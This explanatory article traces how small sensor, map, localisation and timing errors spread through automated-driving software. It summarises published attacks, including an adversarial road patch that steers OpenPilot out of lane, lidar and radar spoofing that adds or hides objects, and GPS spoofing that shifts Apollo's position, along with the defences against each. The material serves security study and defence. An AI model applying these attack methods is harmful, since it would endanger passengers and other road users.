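# How small sensor, map and message errors can lead to unsafe or misaligned driving in automated vehicles

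## How an automated vehicle turns measurements into motion

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. The standard scale of driving automation, SAE J3016, runs from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 4 system drives under limited conditions and never needs a person to take over, and a Level 5 system does so under all conditions. Waymo, an American company whose driverless taxis already carry passengers, reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Other systems still depend on a human supervisor. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a growing class of cars that can drive a whole city trip while the person behind the wheel watches the road and is ready to intervene.

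Automated vehicles act on estimates of what is around them, where they are, what other road users will do, and what to do next. A distortion is any error in a sensor reading, map entry or message, whether from a natural fault or a deliberate attack. Many distortions disappear before they affect the steering or brakes, while others grow as the vehicle processes them. Engineers call the vehicle whose decisions are being discussed the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from the other cars in the scene.

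### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and a car is stopped ahead in its lane. We can trace the ego vehicle's response through Autoware, an open-source driving system with detailed public documentation. Autoware's *Architecture 1.0* divides the default system into sensing, map, localisation, perception (which includes tracking and prediction), planning, control and an interface to the vehicle.

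The vehicle's sensors turn light, laser reflections and radio echoes into images, clouds of 3D points and lists of radar objects. Lidar times reflected laser light to measure the stopped car's distance and shape. A camera can read signs and the colour of a traffic light. Radar measures speed, and Waymo values it because it still works in heavy rain, fog or dust that obscures a camera's view. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate, weighting each sensor by its estimated reliability.

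Localisation is the estimate of the ego vehicle's position and heading. In the default set-up described in Autoware's *Localization*, software matches lidar points against a stored point cloud of the same street. A second estimate comes from motion sensors and the vehicle's measured speed. A filter combines the two and passes position, speed and acceleration to the other stages. The lidar measures the distance to the stopped car, but assigning that car to a lane depends on the map and localisation, so an error in either can place it in the wrong lane.

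Perception turns sensor data into objects, lanes, signs and free space. According to Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, the default neural network searches the lidar points up to 76.8 m ahead, which the ego vehicle covers in about five seconds. It keeps candidate objects that score at least 0.35. A separate method groups neighbouring non-ground points, so it can still detect the stopped car as an obstacle if the network misses it. For traffic lights, the software also merges signals received by V2X, which is radio messaging between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment or networks.

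Tracking links detections over time into one object with a position and velocity. Autoware's tracker accepts up to twelve streams of detections, matches them to the objects it is already tracking, and publishes the result ten times a second. The ego vehicle moves 1.5 m between updates. If one detector misses the stopped car, the tracker keeps tracking it and extrapolates its position to the next publication time.

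Prediction forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Autoware's default method draws likely paths along the map's lanes and does not start without a map. Autoware's *Perception* lists what the resulting message contains for each object: the probability that it exists, a probability for each class, its position, speed and acceleration with their uncertainty, and one or more future paths with a confidence for each.

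The planner is the software that chooses the ego vehicle's manoeuvre and path. Autoware's *Planning* lists its inputs as the map, the ego vehicle's state, predicted objects, traffic signals, a grid that marks blind spots, and obstacle points without shape or speed. For a stopped car, Autoware's obstacle-stop module checks the object's type and its sideways distance from the planned path, then inserts a stop point a set distance before the object. It calculates the braking required and cancels the stop if this exceeds a limit, because its designers did not intend it for emergency braking. A late detection can therefore cause the module to cancel the stop, and other software would then have to make an emergency stop.

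The module also reduces the effect of errors. If the stopped car disappears from the list of detections, the module continues to treat it as present for a set time. Once the ego vehicle has nearly stopped, small shifts in the obstacle's measured position no longer move the stop point, which prevents the vehicle from creeping forward in response to measurement noise.

The planner sends the controller a trajectory, a sequence of points with a speed and acceleration at each. The controller converts it into steering, throttle and braking commands. In Autoware, a command gate at the end of the chain selects either the ordinary command or an emergency one.

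### Learned drivers and onboard agents

An end-to-end driving model learns to map sensor data to a path without hand-built stages in between. Researchers often use the term more loosely. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes systems that represent objects, lanes or occupancy grids internally, as long as those parts are trained to serve the final driving output. UniAD, an influential 2023 model, still performs detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, but its designers organised all these tasks to support planning. Nebot and Berrio Perez date the turning point in commercial use to 2024, when version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one neural network.

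In a modular chain, an engineer can find an error at an interface, as a missing object or a false speed. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describes the opposite extreme, a single network with no separate output for lanes or traffic lights, and lists the difficulty of debugging and validating it as an open problem. Guan and colleagues add that joint training can produce shortcuts, where a model may rely on the ego vehicle's own motion or route and underuse the cameras. A false speed reading could affect such a model more than a degraded image. However, a modular chain loses information at each interface. A detector omits a candidate object that scores just below its threshold, whereas a learned planner might still use the weak signal.

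Waymo combines the two approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which a fast sensor-fusion network and a slower model for unusual scenes both feed a decoder that proposes trajectories, and a separate layer on the vehicle verifies them. Such a layer can enforce a safety envelope, a set of fixed limits on distance, speed and acceleration that proposed actions must satisfy. If the vehicle can no longer drive normally, it performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping or pulling over. In Axios's *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, says that relying on single end-to-end systems introduces risks because even the largest AI models "still hallucinate". Waymo competes with companies that build such systems, so it also has a commercial interest in making this argument.

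A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces a path from images and text, often with a written reasoning trace, so distortions can also enter through language. Onboard agents add memory, goals and tools above the driving software. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) proposes a Personal Agent that interprets what the user wants, a Driving Strategy Agent that suggests manoeuvres, and a fixed, rule-based check between those suggestions and the controls.

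### What "small" means

A distortion can be measured at the input, in changed pixels, centimetres of position error, milliseconds of delay or altered characters in a message, or by its effect on driving. The two measures often differ. A five-metre error in the position of a car in a distant car park may have no effect on driving, while a slight drop in one detection score can remove a stopped car from a detector's output.

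Time is the input for which the effect is easiest to calculate. The distance a vehicle needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t the time before the brakes act and a the deceleration, which the formula treats as constant. At 15 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², the ego vehicle covers 7.5 m before it starts to slow and 18.75 m while braking, or 26.25 m in all. If braking starts another 0.5 s late, the vehicle reaches that same point at about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h). It still has 40% of its original kinetic energy.

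The delay uses up 7.5 m of road that the vehicle needed to shed the last and most important part of its speed. If Δt is the extra delay, the speed at the original stopping point is √(2·a·v·Δt), up to the delay at which the vehicle gets there without having braked at all (1.25 s in this example). Because the speed grows with the square root of the delay, even short delays matter. A delay of 0.1 s leaves 4.2 m/s at that point, and 0.05 s still leaves 3 m/s. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, said "Milliseconds really matter" when discussing an object that appears from behind a parked car in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

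The calculation also shows how much delay a distance error is equivalent to. For a planner that brakes at the last possible moment, overestimating the gap by one metre has the same effect as reacting 67 ms late. A stopping margin absorbs both kinds of error. If the planner aims to stop 5 m short of the car ahead, it can react up to a third of a second late before the margin is used up, without causing a collision.

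### Faults, attacks and tests

Natural faults and attacks can produce the same bad data. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, put an attack in their lowest class of intensity when its effect is invisible or indistinguishable from an ordinary fault. But an attacker can wait until the ego vehicle has little room to stop, whereas fog covers easy and difficult moments alike. Fog can last for a whole journey, though, while an attacker has to keep affecting a moving vehicle from one sensor frame to the next. Continuity is how reliably an error persists across those frames. Zhang and colleagues rate it high only if the attack reliably causes the error in every frame, and no higher than medium if it succeeds in fewer than 90% of them.

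They also warn that a successful attack on one component does not establish harm to the whole system. An attack success rate is the share of trials that meet a study's own criterion, which is often a deviation such as a missed object or a shifted path, so a high rate may involve no crash.

The type of test matters as much. An open-loop test scores the output for fixed inputs, so the output does not affect what the vehicle encounters next. In a closed-loop test, each action changes the next input, as in real driving. The two can give very different results for the late braking in the example. One second after the stopped car comes into range, the vehicle that brakes late is only 0.75 m ahead of the one that braked on time. The gap grows to 3.75 m after two seconds and would reach 7.5 m by the time both had stopped if the road were empty. A test that compares only the first second of a plan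 with a recording would therefore show a minor error.

Guan and colleagues conclude that open-loop scores based on distance from a recorded path give limited evidence of safe driving, and *Closing the Loop* (2025) extends this criticism from planners to prediction models. One reason, according to *CriticalScenes* (2026), is that a path that looks sensible beside a recording may turn out differently when the planner has to replan repeatedly in a scene that responds to the vehicle. Newer open-loop scores, which include collisions and departures from the drivable area, seem to give better evidence. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results on NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recorded sensor data, with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator benchmark. The two benchmarks ranked methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, though only eight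 methods had complete results on both.

Harmful outcomes also come in two kinds. Unsafe behaviour is driving that causes or sharply raises the risk of a collision, a road departure or a dangerous rule violation. Misaligned behaviour is driving that serves a goal the user or operator did not set, even if each manoeuvre is physically safe. For example, a car that follows a false entry in its stored preferences and drives smoothly to the wrong hospital is misaligned, and a check on braking distance would not detect the error. Eslami and Yu argue that small distortions can escalate into either kind, using a severity matrix and example attack chains. These illustrate how escalation could happen but do not measure how often it does.

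### Three ways an error grows

A small change in a value can reverse a decision if it crosses a threshold. With Autoware's default threshold, a score of 0.36 keeps the stopped car in the network's output, while a score of 0.34 removes it. The braking limit has a similar effect. If there is slightly too little room to stop within that limit, the obstacle-stop module cancels its stop. Thresholds also suppress errors, because a change that doesn't cross the threshold doesn't affect the decision.

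An error in an object's measured speed or direction causes an error in its predicted position that grows in proportion to the length of the forecast. If tracking gives the stopped car a false sideways speed of 0.5 m/s, a three-second forecast puts it 1.5 m from its true position, which may be enough to make the lane appear clear. Zhang and colleagues describe the opposite problem, where prediction turns a false moving object at medium range into a conflict close to the ego vehicle, and the planner brakes hard unnecessarily.

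An error in a measurement can change how the vehicle moves, which changes what its sensors measure next. This feedback normally keeps a car in its lane, because when the car drifts, the sensors register the drift and the controller steers back. The correction fails if the error distorts the measurement that should reveal the drift. It can also fail in a model trained to imitate human drivers, because a small deviation takes the vehicle into situations that are rare in the training data, where the model's next output is likely to be worse. Guan and colleagues trace some off-route driving and collisions to this compounding of errors. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* suggests that a similar snowball effect may explain the remaining disagreement between its two benchmarks.

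## How small changes in sensor data alter what the vehicle sees

Most detectors in automated vehicles are neural networks, and a change to their input that a person would hardly notice can make them miss a car or report one that isn't there. Researchers call an input an adversarial example if someone has altered it to cause such an error. Rain, glare and dirt also alter the input, but these changes aren't designed to fool the detector, so they usually have to be much larger to cause the same errors.

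### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose a detector computes a score by multiplying each input value by a weight w and adding up the results. If no input may change by more than ε, the score can move by at most

ε·Σ|w|

If each input can change by at most ε, the score changes most when every input with a positive weight changes by ε in one direction and every input with a negative weight changes by ε in the other. With 100,000 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, a mean absolute weight of 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the largest possible change in the score is 0.01 × 100,000 × 0.001 = 1.0. Each input changes by only 1% of its range, but the effects add up because they all move the score in the same direction.

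Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are all about equally large, the typical shift is ε·√(Σw²), or about 0.003 in this example, roughly 300 times smaller than the shift from an attack. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with image resolution.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed that real networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same argument to apply. Its fast gradient sign method calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error, then changes every pixel by ε in that direction in a single step. One network misclassified 89.4% of these altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of 63–69% for the method on ImageNet, a large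 collection of photographs.

The linear explanation is only partly right. The ImageNet error rate stayed in that narrow range while ε grew sixteenfold, but in a linear model it should have kept rising. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the idea by finding the linear pieces that make up a network's output along a line between two inputs. An image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, though they would share one if the explanation were literally true, and the output changed slope more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. However, *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) points out that approximate linearity explains both why adversarial examples are so common and why simple algorithms find them so easily, while a rival geometric argument explains only why they are common. Both sets of findings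 could hold if the output consists of many small linear pieces but has a fairly steady overall slope. The formula therefore gives only a rough estimate of how far a score can move.

### From a score to an object

Many detectors convert the raw score s into a confidence between 0 and 1 using the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s). A fall of 1.0 in the raw score lowers a confidence of 0.59 to just under Autoware's threshold of 0.35, and the object disappears. A rise of 1.0 raises a confidence of 0.17 to just above the threshold, and an object appears. The same fall lowers a confidence of 0.95 only to 0.87, so the object is still detected. Small changes therefore matter most for objects with middling scores, which are often distant or partly hidden.

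Detectors also tend to propose several boxes for one object. In a step called non-maximum suppression, the software keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any other that overlaps it too much. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a detector proposes two boxes for a stopped car, each 1.8 m wide. One is in the right place and scores 0.62, and the other is 0.5 m to the left and scores 0.60. Their overlap is 1.3/2.3, or 0.57, so with a limit of 0.5 the software keeps only the first. If the first score fell by 0.03, or the second rose by 0.03, the software would keep the second box instead, and the car's reported position would shift half a metre to the left.

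### A wrong lane from a patch on the road

Lane detection produces the shape of a lane rather than a yes-or-no answer, so a distortion can bend the detected lane. The main camera study of this, *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install in more than 80 car models. OpenPilot found lane lines in images from a front camera and steered towards the middle of the lane. The researchers designed a patch that looked like a dirty road repair, using only grey markings darker than the lane paint and leaving the real lane lines visible. An optimisation program chose the pattern that would bend the detected lane most.

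OpenPilot limits how quickly the steering can turn, so even a completely wrong command from one altered camera frame moves a car travelling at 72 km/h sideways by at most 0.3 mm before the next frame. The pattern therefore had to keep working across many frames as the car drifted and the camera's view changed. The researchers simulated the drift and adjusted the later images to match.

The attack was tested on 40 ten-second recordings of real drives, half on highways and half on local roads. Each recording was used twice, once to push the car left and once to push it right, for a total of 80 scenarios. The patch was 5.4 m wide and 24–36 m long, and began 7 m ahead of the car. It changed pixel values by an average of only 2–7% of their range. An attack counted as a success if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react to a hazard. Leaving the lane required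 a sideways shift of 0.735 m on a highway or 0.285 m on a local road. The attack succeeded in at least 97.5% of the scenarios and took about 0.9 seconds on average.

The arrangement of the markings mattered more than their brightness. A patch 12 m long succeeded in 66% of scenarios. Solid white lines drawn in the same area succeeded in only 2.5%, even with the best of all combinations of start and end points at 20 cm spacing.

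The evidence that the patch can cause a crash comes from separate tests. In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions. On a printed road at 1:12 scale, the real camera and software produced a steering command of 24.5° to the left, close to the 23.4° the researchers had designed for. The researchers also drove a real Toyota Camry at 45 km/h past cardboard boxes placed just outside its lane, feeding the false lane lines directly into its software. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs, and its automatic emergency braking never activated. Its lane-departure warning didn't activate either, because it relied on the same false lane lines. None of these tests covered the full sequence from a real patch to a collision. The main tests used a lane model from December 2019, and newer ones may respond differently.

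### Missed and false objects in lidar

A lidar converts a pulse's return time t into a distance, d = c·t/2, where c is the speed of light. A pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds early makes a surface appear 15 m closer. A basic lidar cannot distinguish its own echo from another laser's pulse at the same wavelength, so an attacker with a laser can add false points or mask real ones.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, studied spoofing attacks on nine old and new lidar models. Nearly all earlier work used one older unit, the Velodyne VLP-16, and placed about 200 false points in a chosen shape. The new study placed more than 6,000 on the same unit. A car close ahead normally returns about 2,000 points, so this was enough to draw a complete false car.

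The researchers could not control the shape as precisely on any of the other units. Many newer lidars vary the time between pulses, which manufacturers introduced to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with one another. An attacker cannot predict when these lidars will send a pulse, so the false points scatter by between a metre or two and more than 100 m. When the researchers modelled this scatter, five detector designs reported a false car 16–34% of the time on average, down from 80–100%.

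Those detectors had all been trained on the same dataset, KITTI, and the choice of training data mattered a great deal. Even with the scatter, a design called PointPillars reported the false car in 90% of cases after training on data from Lyft, in every case after training on the nuScenes dataset, and in 16% of cases after training on Waymo's data. The Lyft and nuScenes versions could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which helps them find half-hidden cars but also lets a handful of false points trigger a detection. When the attack tried to hide a real car instead, the ranking largely reversed.

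To hide an object, the attacker floods the lidar with pulses so that the real echoes are lost among false ones. The attacker doesn't need to predict the lidar's timing, so random timing offers less protection. In an outdoor test, the attack hid five real cars from the detector for more than ten seconds. In a simulation, a vehicle running Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, approached another car at 40 km/h. When the attack started 18 m or more from the car, all ten runs ended in a collision, both with old lidars and with a newer one that uses random timing. When it started at 10 m, at most one run ended in a collision.

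One newer unit, the Hesai XT32, resisted the attack. It sends pulses in pairs and appears to accept only echoes with the right interval between them, a technique called pulse fingerprinting. The attack still hid the car from the detector in up to 32% of cases, but it caused no collisions, probably because the tracking software kept track of the car when the detector missed it.

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on a private road. The researchers aimed their equipment at a moving car from up to 110 m away and tried to hide a pedestrian standing 2 m from the driving lane. The first lidar they tested had random timing, and they set the detector's confidence threshold at 0.25 so that it found the pedestrian about 90% of the time without an attack. At 60 km/h, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the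 time until the car was 20 m from the pedestrian, which is roughly the braking distance at that speed, not counting reaction time.

They also developed an attack that overcomes pulse fingerprinting and tested it on another Hesai unit, the AT128. Apollo's detector often missed the pedestrian even without an attack, so the high success rates may overstate the attack's effect.

| Distance to pedestrian | Attack success at 60 km/h | Pedestrian missed without an attack |
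|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 72% | 50% |
| 20–30 m | 50% | 51% |
| 30–40 m | 87% | 47% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 30% |
| 50–70 m | 100% | 0% |

Between 20 and 30 m, the attack made no measurable difference. Beyond 50 m, it turned perfect detection into none at all.

Those tests measured only detection while the car drove past. To see how an automated vehicle would respond, the researchers used a small vehicle running an earlier version of Autoware with an older lidar that lacks random timing. It stopped 7 m before an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at no more than 5 km/h when attacked. In another test, it was travelling at 15 km/h and stopped for a wall that didn't exist. Zhang and colleagues think it is still difficult to place false objects within 5 m of a vehicle that has a modern lidar and a robust detector. Hidden objects therefore seem to be the greater danger for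 newer lidars.

### False objects in radar

An automotive radar sends out radio waves whose frequency rises in repeated sweeps. It calculates distance from the difference in frequency between the outgoing wave and the echo, and speed from the change in the echo's phase between sweeps. At 77 GHz the wavelength is about 4 mm, so an object that moves 1 mm towards the radar shifts the phase by about half a cycle. A false object is convincing only if its measured distance and speed agree. If its distance shrinks by 10 m every second, its measured closing speed must be 10 m/s.

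*Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (Komissarov, 2021) describes how a single attacking radar can make a victim's radar measure false distances and speeds. The attacking radar sets the false distance by controlling the delay of its signal, and the false speed by controlling the phase. In one demonstration, the victim's radar measured an emergency stop that never happened, which could cause a vehicle to brake for no reason. In another, it measured a false acceleration, which may be more dangerous because a vehicle that relied on it could speed up towards slower traffic. Both results concern the radar's measurements, not how a car would respond to them.

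The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) reports that the first systematic experiments on automotive radar made a Tesla Model S's radar report obstacles that weren't there or ignore real ones. *Who is in Control?* (2020) added false obstacles and shifted the apparent positions of real ones on an automated-vehicle testbed, causing the testbed to make hazardous driving decisions. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) created several false moving objects at chosen angles in the 76–78 GHz band that cars use, and used noise to hide real objects from the radar.

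### Rain, glare, dirt and miscalibration

Engineers often study natural distortions with corruption benchmarks. These add rain, fog, blur or sensor noise to recorded data at several strengths and measure how much detection accuracy falls. The tests are usually open-loop, and simulated rain may not reproduce effects such as water on the lens.

Natural distortions rarely push every input in the most harmful direction, but they can be far larger than an attacker's changes. Glare from a low sun can raise every pixel in an area of a camera image to its maximum value, and software cannot recover the lost detail from that image alone.

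Dirt on a lidar weakens the light on the way out and again on the way back. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that reliably detected surfaces reflecting 90% of the light at up to 120 m, but dark surfaces reflecting 10% only up to 50 m. If dirt blocked half the light each way, a quarter of the echo would remain. Because the echo from a large surface weakens with the square of the distance, the range for dark surfaces would fall to about 25 m. That is less than the 26.25 m a vehicle travelling at 54 km/h needs to stop, with the reaction time and braking assumed earlier. Many commercial lidars have a longer range, but the same dirt would still halve it.

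A sensor is miscalibrated when its actual position or angle differs from the one the software assumes. If a lidar points half a degree away from its assumed direction, a car 50 m ahead appears 0.44 m to one side of its true position. Unlike random noise, this error has the same direction in every frame, so averaging over time does not remove it.

In their road-patch study, Sato and colleagues tested whether random noise, blurring, compression and other filters applied to the camera images could disrupt the attack. When the filtering was mild enough for OpenPilot to stay in its lane in every scenario without a patch, the attack still succeeded 99–100% of the time. Stronger filtering weakened the attack but also made the car leave its lane when there was no patch. The lane model could therefore tolerate some random degradation while remaining vulnerable to an optimised pattern.

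Some lidar detectors, such as the Lyft and nuScenes versions of PointPillars, also tolerate a large random loss of points. But in the AT128 results, a detector missed a pedestrian about half the time at 10–40 m even without an attack.

### Defences inside one model or sensor

Adversarial training adds altered examples, labelled with the correct answers, to a network's training data. In the linear model, it favours weights with a smaller total size, so a given ε changes the score less. It can make a network more robust but offers no guarantee, because a network trained to resist small changes to every pixel may still be vulnerable to a patch. It also slows training and often reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

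Certified detection aims to prove that no change within a stated limit can alter the result. If a linear detector's raw score for an object is above the threshold by a margin m, no change smaller than m/Σ|w| per input can remove the detection. In the example with 100,000 inputs, Σ|w| is 100, so a margin of 0.3 protects against changes smaller than 0.003 per input, which is less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

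Calculating exactly how much input change a large neural network can withstand usually takes too long. Some methods instead use a cautious estimate, which may be lower than the true limit. Others run the network on many noisy copies of the input and certify the most common answer with a stated probability. With 100 copies per image and 20 images a second, the network must run 2,000 times a second. In an object detector, the proof must also cover the step that removes overlapping boxes. The guarantee applies only to the kind of change it assumes, so a proof about tiny changes to every pixel does not cover heavy rain or a large patch.

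Randomizing a lidar's pulse timing makes it virtually impossible for an attacker to draw a chosen shape in the point cloud, though the attacker can still flood the sensor. Sato and colleagues studied nine lidars, found that random timing caused no eye-safety risk or loss of range, and recommended it for all future units.

Pulse fingerprinting gives better protection against flooding, but stronger versions of it reduce the lidar's range. Eye-safety rules limit the total laser power, so a lidar that sends N pulses for each measurement must divide the power among them. Its range then falls to roughly 1/√N of the single-pulse range, so four pulses would roughly halve it.

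Nonaka and colleagues try to make the fingerprint harder to match without adding pulses. Their design sends two pulses and randomly varies the interval between them and the ratio of their strengths. It accepts an echo only if both values are close to those it sent. Rain or dirt should weaken the two pulses about equally, so the ratio should stay about the same unless the receiver saturates. In a test with a pedestrian 40 m away, 73% of measurements remained correct under attack, compared with none without this protection.

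In this early laboratory test, Nonaka and colleagues scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the strength check to the recorded data afterwards, so the chip has not yet performed the full check in real time. They tested only the flooding attack, indoors, and note that an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require a different defence.

Software can also look for signs of an attack in the finished point cloud, but it can't restore an echo that the attack has replaced. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that after an attack floods the lidar, the point cloud is close to random noise and has too little structure to recover the scene. Its method uses the full waveform, the record of returning light over time from which a lidar normally extracts only a few points.

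## Errors in position, maps and timing

An error in the ego vehicle's own position, map or clock has much wider effects than a missed detection, because perception, prediction and planning all use that information. If a lidar misses a stopped car, the vehicle is wrong about only one object. Zhang and colleagues list this shared dependence on position among the main findings of their survey.

If localisation reports a heading that is wrong by 1°, the software rotates the whole scene by 1° when it places other cars on the map, even though the sensors measure their positions relative to the ego vehicle correctly. An object 50 m ahead appears 0.87 m to the side of its true position (50 × sin 1°). A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m free on each side, so a car driving normally in the next lane appears to touch the ego vehicle's lane. An error in position, by contrast, shifts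 near and distant objects by the same amount.

Timing errors cause position errors when the vehicle or the objects around it are moving. If the software places a lidar scan on the map using a vehicle position from 0.1 s earlier or later, every point shifts by 1.5 m along the road at 15 m/s. If the vehicle is turning at 20° per second, the same mismatch also rotates the scene by 2°, which moves an object 50 m away by about 1.7 m.

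### How a filter weighs a new position

Localisation software usually combines its sources with a Kalman filter. To see how it works, consider only the vehicle's sideways position. The filter stores an estimate x and a variance P, whose square root is the typical error it expects in that estimate. When a new measurement z arrives with variance R, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

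new x = x + K·(z − x), where K = P/(P + R)

The fraction K is called the Kalman gain. After the update, the variance falls to (1 − K)·P. It rises again before the next measurement because the estimate relies on imperfect motion sensors until then.

Most filters also have an outlier test, or gate. A three-sigma gate discards any measurement that differs from the estimate by more than 3·√(P + R). The table shows what happens if a satellite receiver with a typical error of 10 cm (R = 0.01 m²) reports a false position at the edge of the gate. The last column gives the gate for the next lidar position, assuming that position has the same variance and arrives immediately.

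| P before the false position | Gain K | Gate | Shift in the estimate | Gate for the next lidar position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 m² | 0.20 | 0.34 m | 0.07 m | 0.33 m |
| 0.04 m² | 0.80 | 0.67 m | 0.54 m | 0.40 m |
| 0.25 m² | 0.96 | 1.53 m | 1.47 m | 0.42 m |

Raising P from 0.04 to 0.25 m² increases the gain from 0.80 to 0.96 and widens the gate from 0.67 to 1.53 m. Both changes are sensible if the measurement is genuine, since a filter with a poor estimate should rely heavily on a good reading. But they also let a more distant false position through the gate and give it almost full weight.

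The last column shows why the error can persist. Accepting the false position lowers the filter's variance, so the filter accepts the next lidar position only if it lies within about 0.4 m of the new estimate. In the bottom two rows, the estimate has already moved further than that, so the filter discards the correct lidar position as an outlier and keeps the false one.

### Driving a car off the road with false satellite signals

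In GPS spoofing, an attacker transmits fake satellite signals stronger than the real ones, so the receiver calculates a position the attacker has chosen. Many researchers expected sensor fusion to defeat this, since satellite data is only one of several inputs. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested that expectation on Baidu Apollo's localisation filter, which combines satellite, lidar and motion data and had a reported accuracy of 5.4 cm.

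Apollo steers towards the middle of its lane, so if its estimated position shifts to the right, the car moves left by the same amount. On a local road, a shift of 0.895 m takes the car off the pavement and a shift of 2.405 m puts it in the oncoming lane. On a highway, the figures are 1.945 m and 2.855 m. Apollo's perception software detects obstacles but relies on localisation to detect that the car is leaving the road.

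The researchers first searched for the largest shift an attacker could cause in ten seconds. In a four-minute drive recorded in Sunnyvale, California, the best attack shifted the position estimate by less than 0.895 m in 76% of the ten-second windows. The first false position moved the estimate by at most 6 cm, similar to the top row of the table, and five lidar positions then arrived to correct it before the next satellite position. In a simulated drive without sensor noise, the shift never exceeded 7.6 cm.

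In 14% of the windows from the real drive, however, the shift exceeded 2 m. It grew exponentially until the filter began rejecting the lidar positions, which the researchers call a take-over effect. This tended to happen when the filter's variance was already high and the variance given for the lidar matching was high too. Ordinary sensor noise and matching errors had created the opportunity for the attack.

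An attacker in a following car can't see those variances. In the researchers' method, FusionRipper, the attacker first applies a small, constant false offset and watches whether the victim's car drifts in its lane. If satellite and lidar positions are equally precise and lidar reports five times as often, the estimate should settle about a sixth of the way towards the false position. If the lidar's typical error grows fivefold, it should settle about five-sixths of the way. A visible drift suggests that the filter is giving satellite data heavy weight, and the attacker then increases the offset.

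Shen and colleagues ran FusionRipper on six recorded drives, starting the attack at every possible moment. With two minutes available, at least 97% of attempts on every recording produced a shift large enough to take the car off the road, and at least 91.3% produced one large enough to take it into the oncoming lane. On the Sunnyvale recording, the full method produced the off-road shift in 98% of attempts, compared with 14% for the constant offset alone, 10% for the growing offset alone and about 4% for random false positions.

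Those rates use the best settings for each recording, found by trying many combinations. Settings chosen from other recordings made with the same vehicle still worked about 84% of the time for leaving the road and 81% for entering the oncoming lane. Success was measured by the shift in the estimated position rather than by crashes. Adding Apollo's steering controller to the test on the Sunnyvale recording hardly changed the results. In a simulator, a car driven by the complete system hit a road barrier and a stop sign. The researchers did not attack a real automated vehicle because of cost and legal restrictions on transmitting false signals.

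The study's most doubtful assumption is that an attacker can place the false position with a typical error of about 6 cm. When the researchers tripled this error to 17 cm, the success rates on the Sunnyvale recording fell to 84% and 74%. Zhang and colleagues say that real spoofing is often accurate only to within metres, and that the main difficulty is sustaining it. Errors of metres are far larger than those tested, so the success rates above 90% may not carry over to real roads.

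The vehicle's own motion may also affect spoofing. According to *The Ghost Navigator*, earlier research largely overlooked this effect. The project examined high-speed cruising, accelerating from a standstill, and switching from braking to accelerating in a turn.

### Stale maps and maps built while driving

Even perfect localisation can't correct an out-of-date map. Suppose roadworks move a 3.5 m wide lane 1 m to the right, but the stored map still shows its old position. A 1.8 m wide car that follows the centre of the old lane will extend 0.15 m over the new lane's left line.

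An outdated map can also affect localisation. Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues found in *WIP* that one widely used method of matching lidar scans to the map relies mainly on nearby structures. If builders have removed a wall or put up a fence, the match may become less certain. The filter then gives less weight to lidar and more to satellite data, which is the condition that FusionRipper exploits. The effect may be worse if the match is wrong but its reported variance is still low, because the filter will then follow the incorrect match.

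Detailed maps are expensive to make and soon go out of date, so some companies now have vehicles build them as they drive. A neural network takes images from cameras around the vehicle and draws road edges, lane dividers and crossings as lines. This avoids the problem of old data, but a distortion in the cameras can change the map.

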